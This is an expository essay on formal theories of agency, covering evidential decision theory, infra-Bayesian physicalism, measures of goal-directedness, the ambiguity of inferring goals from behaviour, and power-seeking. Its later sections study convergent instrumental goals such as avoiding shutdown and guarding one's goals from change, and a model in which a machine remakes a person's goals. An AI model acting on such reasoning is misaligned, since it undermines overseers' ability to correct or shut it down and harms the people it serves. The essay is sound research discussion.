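One remedy is to make the agent take any action that it proves it will not take. If its reasoning is consistent, it can then never find such a proof. Another remedy is to have the agent occasionally choose at random, so that every action keeps a positive probability. But a random choice can be misleading evidence about a deliberate one. If a predictor can foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones, the agent will learn the wrong lesson about Newcomb's problem from its random choices.

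### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a "universe", which includes a policy for the agent and an environment. After every round the agent updates its beliefs on both its action and its observation, so its own behaviour can be evidence about the rest of the world.

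The choice of rule matters most when the world contains similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting earns it one more point whatever the copy does. An evidential agent that knows about the copy expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

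Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible. They also note that it suits current foundation models, the large models behind most AI systems, because these estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions. They left out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the game repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation plays no part. Both start with some probability that the other player is a copy. Suppose this is 0.2, and that a share *m* of the alternative policies, weighted by their prior probability, would also have defected in every round so far. After those rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

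0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*m*)

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once the probability exceeds ½. At first *m* is 1 and the probability is 0.2, so both defect. Each round in which they do the same thing rules out some of the alternatives, and if *m* falls below 0.25, both cooperate from then on. If *m* never falls that far, they defect forever, although they are identical and would both gain by cooperating.

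The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a high initial probability for copies, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They also prove that a universal prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, since agents and environments that share parts have shorter joint descriptions. These results give a principled reason to take similarity seriously, but they do not determine a particular probability, and the strength of the link depends on the reference machine.

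The same behaviour can also come from a different theory combined with different beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues describe a conventional agent that wrongly believes its own move causes its opponent's. With the right prior, it also learns to cooperate. An observer who saw only the cooperation could not tell whether the agent had good evidential reasons or a false belief about causes.

For any of this to work, an agent's hypotheses must include the universe it lives in. This is difficult because that universe contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents that are predicting it. Ordinary AIXI doesn't meet this requirement, since none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictor can make consistent predictions about worlds whose inhabitants use that same predictor. Agents can therefore, in principle, model one another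 without an endless regress.

The framework also requires the agent to give every action a positive probability, which avoids dividing by zero. A broad enough prior does this automatically, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. But the agent's estimate for an action it rarely takes still comes from hypotheses it has never tested.

This allows the dogmatic prior again, but the action no longer has to cause the disaster. The agent may treat any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, and for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which every agent regards its own policy as best and observes nothing that contradicts this.

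### Agents that look for themselves in the universe

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take another approach in *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the theory on which Kosoy's protocol for adopting other agents' goals depends. Kosoy explains it in the interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian agent uses one. It scores each policy by its worst expected result across the set and chooses the policy with the best score. For example, if the probability of winning $10 lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent values the bet at $3. This is meant to let an agent reason about a world too large for it to model completely. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs this because it cannot simulate a predictor that is simulating it.

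The "physicalism" concerns how hypotheses describe the world. AIXI's hypotheses predict what the agent will observe, so some strange hypotheses count as simple. Kosoy's example is an AI with a towel over its camera. The rule "when every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" takes few extra bits to state in terms of pixels, so the AI has to take it seriously. The same rule would be extremely complicated to state in terms of particles and fields, because it would have to single out one camera. A physicalist hypothesis therefore describes the universe from no particular viewpoint, and it also describes the results of computations.

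The agent must then find itself in this universe by looking for places where its own program runs. Kosoy tests whether the universe runs a program by comparing the physical worlds that would result if the program gave two different outputs. If the worlds differ, the universe runs the program; otherwise, there is no reason to think that it does.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines its own program receiving a red room as input and outputting "raise the left hand", then imagines it outputting "raise the right hand" instead. If changing the output would change the physical world, the hypothesis implies that the agent will see a red room.

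The agent uses the same kind of supposition to make decisions. For each policy, it supposes that its program produces the outputs the policy requires, and calculates the worst expected result. These suppositions don't contradict its beliefs, because its set of distributions leaves its own output open. The resulting behaviour is close to functional decision theory. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a causal version would be considerably more complicated, since it would have to define time and causation. The easiest theory to formalise therefore depends on the framework, so ease of formalisation is weak evidence that a theory is right.

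Kosoy and Appel also had to decide which outputs count as the agent's own. Somebody might run the agent's program with false memories. If the agent had to allow for this in every decision, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. They therefore hold it responsible only for decisions at the end of a continuous history, in which the universe also ran its program at every earlier step. This restriction is reasonable, but it is an addition to the instruction to maximise expected utility.

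### The monotonicity principle

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also limits an agent's preferences to which computations run and what their results are. A physicalist paperclip maximiser, for example, wants the universe to run computations that simulate a world full of paperclips. It has no reason to prefer metal paperclips to simulated ones. The number of identical copies of a computation doesn't matter either. Kosoy defends this by asking whether a computer that computes every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains one copy of a program or two.

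The *monotonicity principle* is harder to accept. It requires that running an additional program never makes things worse by the agent's standards, so the agent can be indifferent to a program but cannot want it not to run. In Filan's interview, Kosoy agrees that such an agent could not welcome a program that simulates a happy person while objecting to one that simulates a person who wishes not to exist.

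The principle follows from how the agent handles uncertainty. It can be certain that a program is running, but never that one isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal the program at a smaller scale. If the agent wanted to prevent a program from running, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway. No action could improve that worst case, so the preference could not affect the agent's actions.

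It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, disconnected world can never do harm on balance. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. Kosoy calls the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that these consequences seem to contradict human preferences, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. They suggest, among other possibilities, that humans are imperfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the theory, or that people should accept its consequences.

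This is a serious defect for a designer who wants to derive goals from rationality alone. The theory was meant to specify how an agent should reason about its place in the world, but it also requires the agent to rank any existence at least as high as nonexistence, which is a value judgement that many people reject.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement by changing the rule for deciding which programs run. The new rule starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as its physical description allows. An agent can then conclude that a program is not running, and can prefer that it not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning, because the agent's conclusions about which programs run may no longer be consistent when it describes the same world in more detail.

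### What "act rationally" leaves open

Telling a machine to act rationally does not settle what it should do in the twin prisoner's dilemma, even if it knows the payoffs. A machine that uses causal decision theory defects, while one that uses evidential decision theory and is unsure whether its opponent is a copy of itself may cooperate or defect, depending on its prior probability that the opponent is a copy. The designer therefore has to specify both the decision theory and the prior. A machine embedded in its world also needs a way to reason about actions it will not take.

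A machine left to choose its own decision theory would have to compare the candidates using the theory it started with. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would change itself to take one box if the predictor studies it after the change. If the predictor had studied it before the change, it would still take both boxes, because the change could not have affected the prediction. An evidential agent would change itself to take one box in either case. The two agents would therefore still act differently in some cases after improving themselves, even if both had the same information and reasoned perfectly.

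The utility function still has to come from outside the decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that wanted to end up with as little money as possible would take both boxes under evidential decision theory and one box under causal decision theory.

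## Identifying agents and their goals from behaviour

A machine could get a utility function from the people around it, even if it gets none from a measure of intelligence or a decision theory. It would have to distinguish people from objects, then infer what the people want from what they do. Both steps need a test for whether something has a goal, and most available tests develop an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

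Dennett observed that we can predict what a system will do by applying the laws of physics to its parts, which he called the physical stance, or "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. On this view, it makes sense to credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The intentional stance suits the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network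 would mostly be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, so a system doesn't have to plan to count as having a goal.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent is described by a goal, and it takes one of the best actions for that goal except in a certain fraction of cases, when it errs. Let *M*(device) be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, and *M*(agent) the same average over all the goals. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

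*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent's goal was to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the triangle's path. Lower values are better, and a difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one.

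| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

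These verdicts, including the one on the clumsy route to the blue balloon, match what most people would say. But they depend on which explanations the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. When the observer allowed agents only a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and the device explanation 64.5, where lower is better, so the observer classed the triangle as a device. When the observer allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.3, and the observer classed the triangle as an agent.

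The result also depends on how the observer measures complexity. If only program length counts, a device can contain an interpreter that runs any agent, so describing a system as an agent never saves more than a fixed number of bits. If computing time also counts, the agent description may have the advantage, because its planning time is not counted, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by counting the length of the goal twice. They call their definition of agency relative, which is not a problem for an observer who wants good predictions. But if a machine serves whatever it classifies as an agent, the same adjustment could decide whether it serves a particular person.

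### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Some systems pursue a goal more consistently than others, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much an observer's predictions of a system's behaviour improve on random guessing when the observer assumes that the system pursues a given utility function with some level of competence.

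In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The observer's model assigns each direction *d* a probability proportional to *e*^(β*U*(*d*)), where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the predicted moves are random, and as β grows they lead to the cheese more reliably. This policy is the most random of all those with the same success rate, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal. The score uses the β at which the model best predicts the mouse's behaviour.

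If the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best model does so too, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum for this problem, 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, which lets the model predict its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that one could give negative scores to policies that do worse than chance. A machine that used the unsigned score to decide what to give the mouse might bring it cheese that it was trying to avoid.

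When the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind can push an agent towards a cliff. As they replaced more of a good policy's moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the target area from one square to four and examined the best policy for each size. That policy's score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies do well when the target is large. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares and so seemed to want only those, which made the best-fitting goal narrower than the true one.

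A measure of goal-directedness can also score a means as highly as the end it serves. Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only through where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards its location as towards eating. This helps an observer detect a distant goal from the more immediate effects of the mouse's behaviour, but a helper who mistook the location for the goal might carry the mouse there even after somebody had removed the cheese.

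The utility functions must also not depend on the agent's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

### Optimisation power and Kosoy's measure

Yudkowsky proposed measuring how strongly a process has steered the world by asking what share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one. Expressed in bits, the optimisation power is

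−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Eight books can be arranged on a shelf in 40,320 orders. If only alphabetical order is acceptable, a librarian who achieves it has exerted about 15.3 bits of optimisation power. If half of all the orders would have been as good, the figure is 1 bit. The measure needs a ranking of outcomes and a way to count them. If the ranking can be chosen freely, the measure applies to anything, even a heap of books that fell on the floor, because some ranking puts that exact heap first.

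Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence charges for such rankings. It asks how complex a program must be to do as well as the policy π by some utility function *U*, given some beliefs ζ about the environment. The policy has an intelligence of at least *g* if there are a *U* and a ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

*K*(π′) ≥ *K*(*U*) + *D*(ζ₀‖ζ) + *g*

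*K* is Kolmogorov complexity, ζ₀ is a universal prior, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the beliefs ζ depart from ζ₀. Suppose the utility function takes 60 bits, the beliefs take 40, and no program shorter than 500 bits does as well as π. Then the intelligence of π is at least 400. A contrived goal does not make the heap of books count as intelligent. A utility function that rewards only one exact behaviour takes about as many bits to specify as the behaviour itself, so *g* is about zero.

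Switching to another reference machine changes the score by at most a fixed number of bits, but it can reverse the order in which universal intelligence ranks the same policies. An infinite score means that no computable policy does as well, and whether a policy has one doesn't depend on the machine.

A policy always does as well as itself, so *g* can never exceed *K*(π). A 300-bit learning algorithm that mastered every game would score no more than 300. Another of Kosoy's versions avoids this by counting computation as well as length. It adds to the program's length the memory, and the logarithm of the time, needed to run the policy and to produce it, which for a neural network would include training. Searching through all possible *n*-bit answers then counts for about as much as containing an *n*-bit answer, so a short program can get a high score by doing a lot of computation.

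Kosoy included the penalty for beliefs to stop anyone encoding a policy in them, but as written it seems too small to do so. The dogmatic prior, under which any departure from a chosen policy probably leads to hell, still contains the universal prior with a weight of about ε. Its divergence is therefore at most about −log₂ ε bits, or seven bits when ε is 0.01, however elaborate the policy. A long list of arbitrary actions that earned a modest reward could score almost its full length, as the behaviour of an agent that believes doing anything else would probably lead to hell. Taking the divergence in the opposite direction would penalise the full length of the list.

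### Finding whom to serve

Kosoy's protocol for making a machine serve its makers, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, uses a measure of this kind to identify agents among the programs that are running in the world according to infra-Bayesian physicalism. The protocol also checks how causally close each candidate is to the machine, because the programmers could have prevented its existence, and perhaps the investors who paid them and the engineers who made the chips could have too.

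Having found its user, the machine considers what the user might want and gives each utility function a weight proportional to

2^(−*K*(*U*)) / (share of policies that do at least as well by *U*)

The denominator is small if the user's behaviour achieves *U* unusually well, so this rewards optimisation power and penalises complexity.

Much depends on how the machine counts the policies. Suppose a user's behaviour takes 500 bits to describe and covers 2,000 yes-or-no choices. The candidates are a natural goal that takes 40 bits and the contrived goal of behaving exactly as the user does, which takes 500.

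If simpler policies count for more, policies with about 2^(−500) of the total weight satisfy the contrived goal, which gives that goal a weight of about 1. If policies with a 2^(−300) share do as well as the user by the natural goal, that goal has a far higher weight, 2²⁶⁰. If every sequence of choices counts equally instead, one in 2²⁰⁰⁰ satisfies the contrived goal, which raises its weight to 2¹⁵⁰⁰. The user makes mistakes, so perhaps one sequence in 2⁹⁰⁰ does as well by the natural goal, which gives it a weight of 2⁸⁶⁰. The contrived goal now has the higher weight, so the machine would conclude that its user wants only to keep acting in exactly the same way.

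### One policy, opposite goals

A person's behaviour can fit several accounts of their goals, including having none. For example, a person who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when the sun shines may want to stay dry and act sensibly. They may also want to get wet and always choose the worst way to do it, or have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations fit every choice the person will ever make about the umbrella, but a helper would respond to each very differently.

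Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this ambiguity precise. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = *p*(*R*) and tries to infer *p* and *R* from it.

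For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return π. Three explanations of this degenerate kind are easy to construct:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
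- a planner that takes whichever action brings the least immediate reward, with the rewards of the second explanation made negative.

The last of these uses a trick that works on any explanation, including the correct one. Define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

so a person who competently pursues *R* behaves exactly like one who incompetently pursues −*R*.

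More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer also cannot choose a course of action that is safe whether the person wants *R* or −*R*. Suppose the best available course is worth 10 by *R* and the worst is worth −10. A course worth *x* falls short of the best by 10 − *x* if the person wants *R*, and by 10 + *x* if the person wants −*R*. The two shortfalls add up to 20, so one of them is at least 10, half the largest shortfall possible.

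### Why simplicity does not choose

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations makes this problem worse, although it solves similar problems in many other inferences. Any explanation of a policy also generates the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can hardly be simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations are almost as simple as the policy, since a short program can build each of them from π.

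A realistic explanation has to contain more, because it must specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to adopt one standard of rationality, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals, and even in one individual after hearing an argument. None of this information follows from the policy.

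This part of the case is a conjecture supported by examples, not a proof. The result about opposite goals does not depend on it, because putting a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward takes only a few bits. Even if the correct explanation were the simplest, the one with the opposite goals would be almost as simple. Someone could design a programming language that gives the correct explanation a one-bit code, but they would already have to know which explanation is correct.

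They also consider other versions of simplicity. Counting computing time as part of complexity still leaves the planner that always returns π simple, because it takes no longer to run than π. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the explanation with no reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the one in which the reward contains the whole policy. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these extremes, but other degenerate explanations could split the complexity evenly.

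### Interpretations with beliefs

An observer usually has to guess what an agent believes as well as what it wants, so more interpretations can fit the same behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret a system as trying to succeed at least once in an environment it believes it inhabits. Every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. A system has an interpretation that makes its behaviour uniquely optimal if and only if that behaviour is deterministic. The proof relies on interpreting the system as believing that success would become impossible if it ever acted differently.

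A clock therefore qualifies as a perfectly rational agent. McGregor and colleagues say the result is in a sense a "no-go theorem" for anyone hoping to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. In the mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether it is possible in principle to separate agents from devices, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The theorem rules out a test based on consistency alone, but not one that also penalises contrived beliefs and goals.

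Even a sensible interpretation may not separate what an agent believes from what it wants. In another of their examples, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in the first round. It is then in situation X if it succeeded and situation Y if it failed, but it can't tell which. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who tried to infer its beliefs from this choice might think it was sure of being in Y, even though X is nine times as likely.

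*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse looks for cheese on a grid that contains none, where searching and wandering look alike. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every such mouse a score of 0, which seems fair because the mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether it is searching.

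Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or store the food for later. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering the mouse alternatives, but each answer allows a more detailed question. Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each animal's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the observer has to model one mouse modelling the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. A machine looking for its makers would face this problem constantly, because people spend much of their time reacting to one another.

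### Evidence from inside the system

Two systems with the same policy may compute it differently, and the difference can be evidence about their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be reasoning from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be reasoning from his confidence. We would conclude that she wanted the money if her program estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called when they were above one half, and that she wanted Bob to win if it estimated them from his manner and called when they were below one half.

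This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and neurons have no names to suggest what they represent.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, state conditions for an interpretation that assigns a set of beliefs to each of a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state of the world.) When an input changes the system's state, the new beliefs must be the ones that Bayes' rule would produce from the old, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. These conditions exclude many careless interpretations, but they require only that the beliefs be consistent with one another, not that they be true. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so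 the system alone doesn't determine its goal.

Experiments on neural networks have had mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for anyone to identify the goal by inspecting a network. The experiment covered only two artificial tasks and two kinds of classifier, and it used the raw weights rather than what the networks computed while running.

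Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined that internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in grids 7 to 15 squares wide. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

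When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only its movements might conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals. The researchers guess that it had learned from its training data that keys usually help in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the reconstruction identified around 70 per cent of the cells correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. They infer that many apparent failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the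 goal.

This is a promising way to distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual desire, but the evidence is modest. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent), so some wrong moves may have matched the reconstruction by chance. Altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the grid they reconstructed. They also knew the goal because they had put it in the prompt. To attribute a wrong move to a mistaken belief, they had to assume that the model was still trying to reach the square.

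### Assumptions that would break the tie

People regularly infer one another's wishes and often agree about them, despite facing the same ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. A machine would need similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because they include a view of what counts as acting rationally.

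The most useful assumption is that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the person who wants to be wet but always fails, and Kosoy's measure includes it. A policy that achieves *R* well usually achieves −*R* badly, so some very short program would achieve −*R* better, and the explanation that uses −*R* scores nothing. The explanation with no reward fails for a similar reason, because every program does equally well when all outcomes have the same value. Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy determines its utility function closely enough for a helper to act well by that function, even if other functions also fit. She now thinks her exact statement of the conjecture is false, though a different version may be true.

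Assuming competence also means interpreting some mistakes as wishes. Suppose a utility function for finishing work on time takes 60 bits, and a program would need 500 bits to do as well by that function as a certain person does. Adding a fondness for last-minute panic to the function takes another 15 bits. If a program would then need 540 bits to match the person, the score rises from 440 (500 − 60) to 465 (540 − 75), ignoring the penalty for beliefs. The machine would infer that the person enjoys the panic and might arrange for more of it. Assuming that people make random errors has the same weakness, because a mistake that someone repeats every week does not look random.

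Another assumption is that goals can concern the state of the world but not the agent's own actions. This rules out the second and third degenerate explanations, but the designer then has to decide which features of the world people might care about. It also excludes some human goals, because some people care about how they act. A promise-keeper, for instance, values keeping promises as well as the results.

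Knowing an agent's beliefs would also help identify its goal. According to Arghal and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by placing it in a series of specially designed environments. This requires the agent to see everything relevant, pursue its goal perfectly, and generalise perfectly to each new environment. People don't meet any of these conditions, and most would object to a machine rearranging their lives to see how they reacted.

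Correct assumptions would still not guarantee good service, because the machine can change the behaviour it is learning from. In a model by Armstrong and Mindermann, a machine can leave a person alone or remake them into a perfect pursuer of some new goal that the machine chooses. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 0.6 by their present goal. The remade person would achieve the new goal completely, for a value of 1, while the old goal would still be 0.595 satisfied. If the machine gives a probability of just 2 per cent to the idea that the new goal is what the person really wants after the change, remaking them has an expected value of

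0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.595 ≈ 0.603

and the machine goes ahead. With somebody who makes mistakes, it doesn't even need the 2 per cent. It can gain by turning them into a flawless pursuer of the goal they already have.

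## Defining intelligence without naming a goal

To infer people's goals from their behaviour, a machine needs a standard of competent behaviour, but most standards so far refer to a goal or a reward. Jessica Taylor tries to avoid this by looking for achievements that agents with very different goals have in common. A series of essays on the online forum LessWrong describes Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), which replaces goals with examples of right action. A theory from 2026 uses physics to compare the work an agent does with the information it uses up.

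### What paperclip and staple machines share

Taylor's critic, who expects staples from a paperclip maximiser, judges the machine by a goal it doesn't have. A fairer test would compare what a paperclip machine and a staple machine do before they make anything. Both would need vast amounts of energy, perhaps from the nuclear fuel in stars, and would spread through the universe to collect it. They would behave much alike until late in the universe's history, when one would make paperclips and the other staples.

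Getting energy is a convergent instrumental goal, an intermediate aim that helps with almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are the best-known advocates of this idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists other candidates, including staying alive, protecting one's final goals from change, gathering information, improving one's own thinking and keeping options open. Taylor proposes, as a rough first attempt, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve goals like these. "Tends to" allows for bad luck, much as Legg and Hutter do by averaging over many environments.

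Taylor's definition corrects one oddity of universal intelligence, which gives its lowest score to a version of AIXI that minimises reward. That agent would usually benefit from energy and information as much as AIXI does, so Taylor's definition should rank the two about equally.

### Goals as what is left over

Taylor also proposes measuring intelligence first, then looking for differences between equally intelligent agents and treating those differences as candidates for goals. The usual approach starts with a goal and measures how well an agent pursues it.

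Taylor illustrates this with three states: start, left and right. From start the agent can move left or right, and then it stays there forever. The agent has a value function *V*, which gives every state a number and satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max Σ *t*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

Here *t*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, the sum runs over every *s*′, and "max" picks the best action. A state is therefore worth what the agent can expect from its best action. Unlike the usual equation in reinforcement learning, this one has no rewards.

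Left and right lead only to themselves, so the equation allows any values for them. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, start must be worth 5, and the agent goes right. If the values of left and right are swapped, the agent goes left and is no less intelligent. Changing only the value of start to 7 breaks the equation and can lead the agent to make a worse choice. If it first had to choose between start and a fourth state worth 6, it would choose start, expecting 7, and end up with 5.

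The values of left and right therefore work like goals, while the value of start follows from them. In larger problems, where an agent can return to earlier situations, it is much harder to tell which values can change freely. Some changes, such as adding a habit of digging a ditch and filling it in again, also make an agent less capable. Taylor thinks the approach might suit a mouse, whose brain may hold learned values of situations without any explicit utility function.

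This method explains what a goal is without assuming one, but it cannot help anyone choose a goal. An agent's goal, as the method identifies it, can vary while the agent's intelligence stays the same, so intelligence gives no reason to prefer one goal to another.

Some goals do lower an agent's score. An impatient agent neglects to gather energy because it wants results soon. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible achieves almost none of the usual instrumental goals, even if it is brilliant at planning. Taylor accepts that such goals make an agent less intelligent, but this is close to the mistake about the staples. Other goals raise the score by accident. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics, some of which want to build arrangements of matter that happen to be quantum computers. Those that build them would gain powerful technology without understanding it,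 and so would count as more intelligent than others with the same mistaken beliefs.

### Which intermediate goals count

An intermediate goal is convergent only relative to some range of final goals, so Taylor's definition requires a way to count or weight them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the formula as

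Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ · **E**[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is the discount factor. **E** averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, ½. If it enters a room with three states and can settle in any of them, its power is the average value of the highest of the three rewards, ¾. Entering the room is better than shutting down for most reward functions, so avoiding shutdown looks like a convergent instrumental goal.

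Thorstad shows that this conclusion is fragile by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and the agent can move freely between them, its power there is 12/13, or about 0.92. By the same reasoning, most agents should now prefer counting sheep to entering the room.

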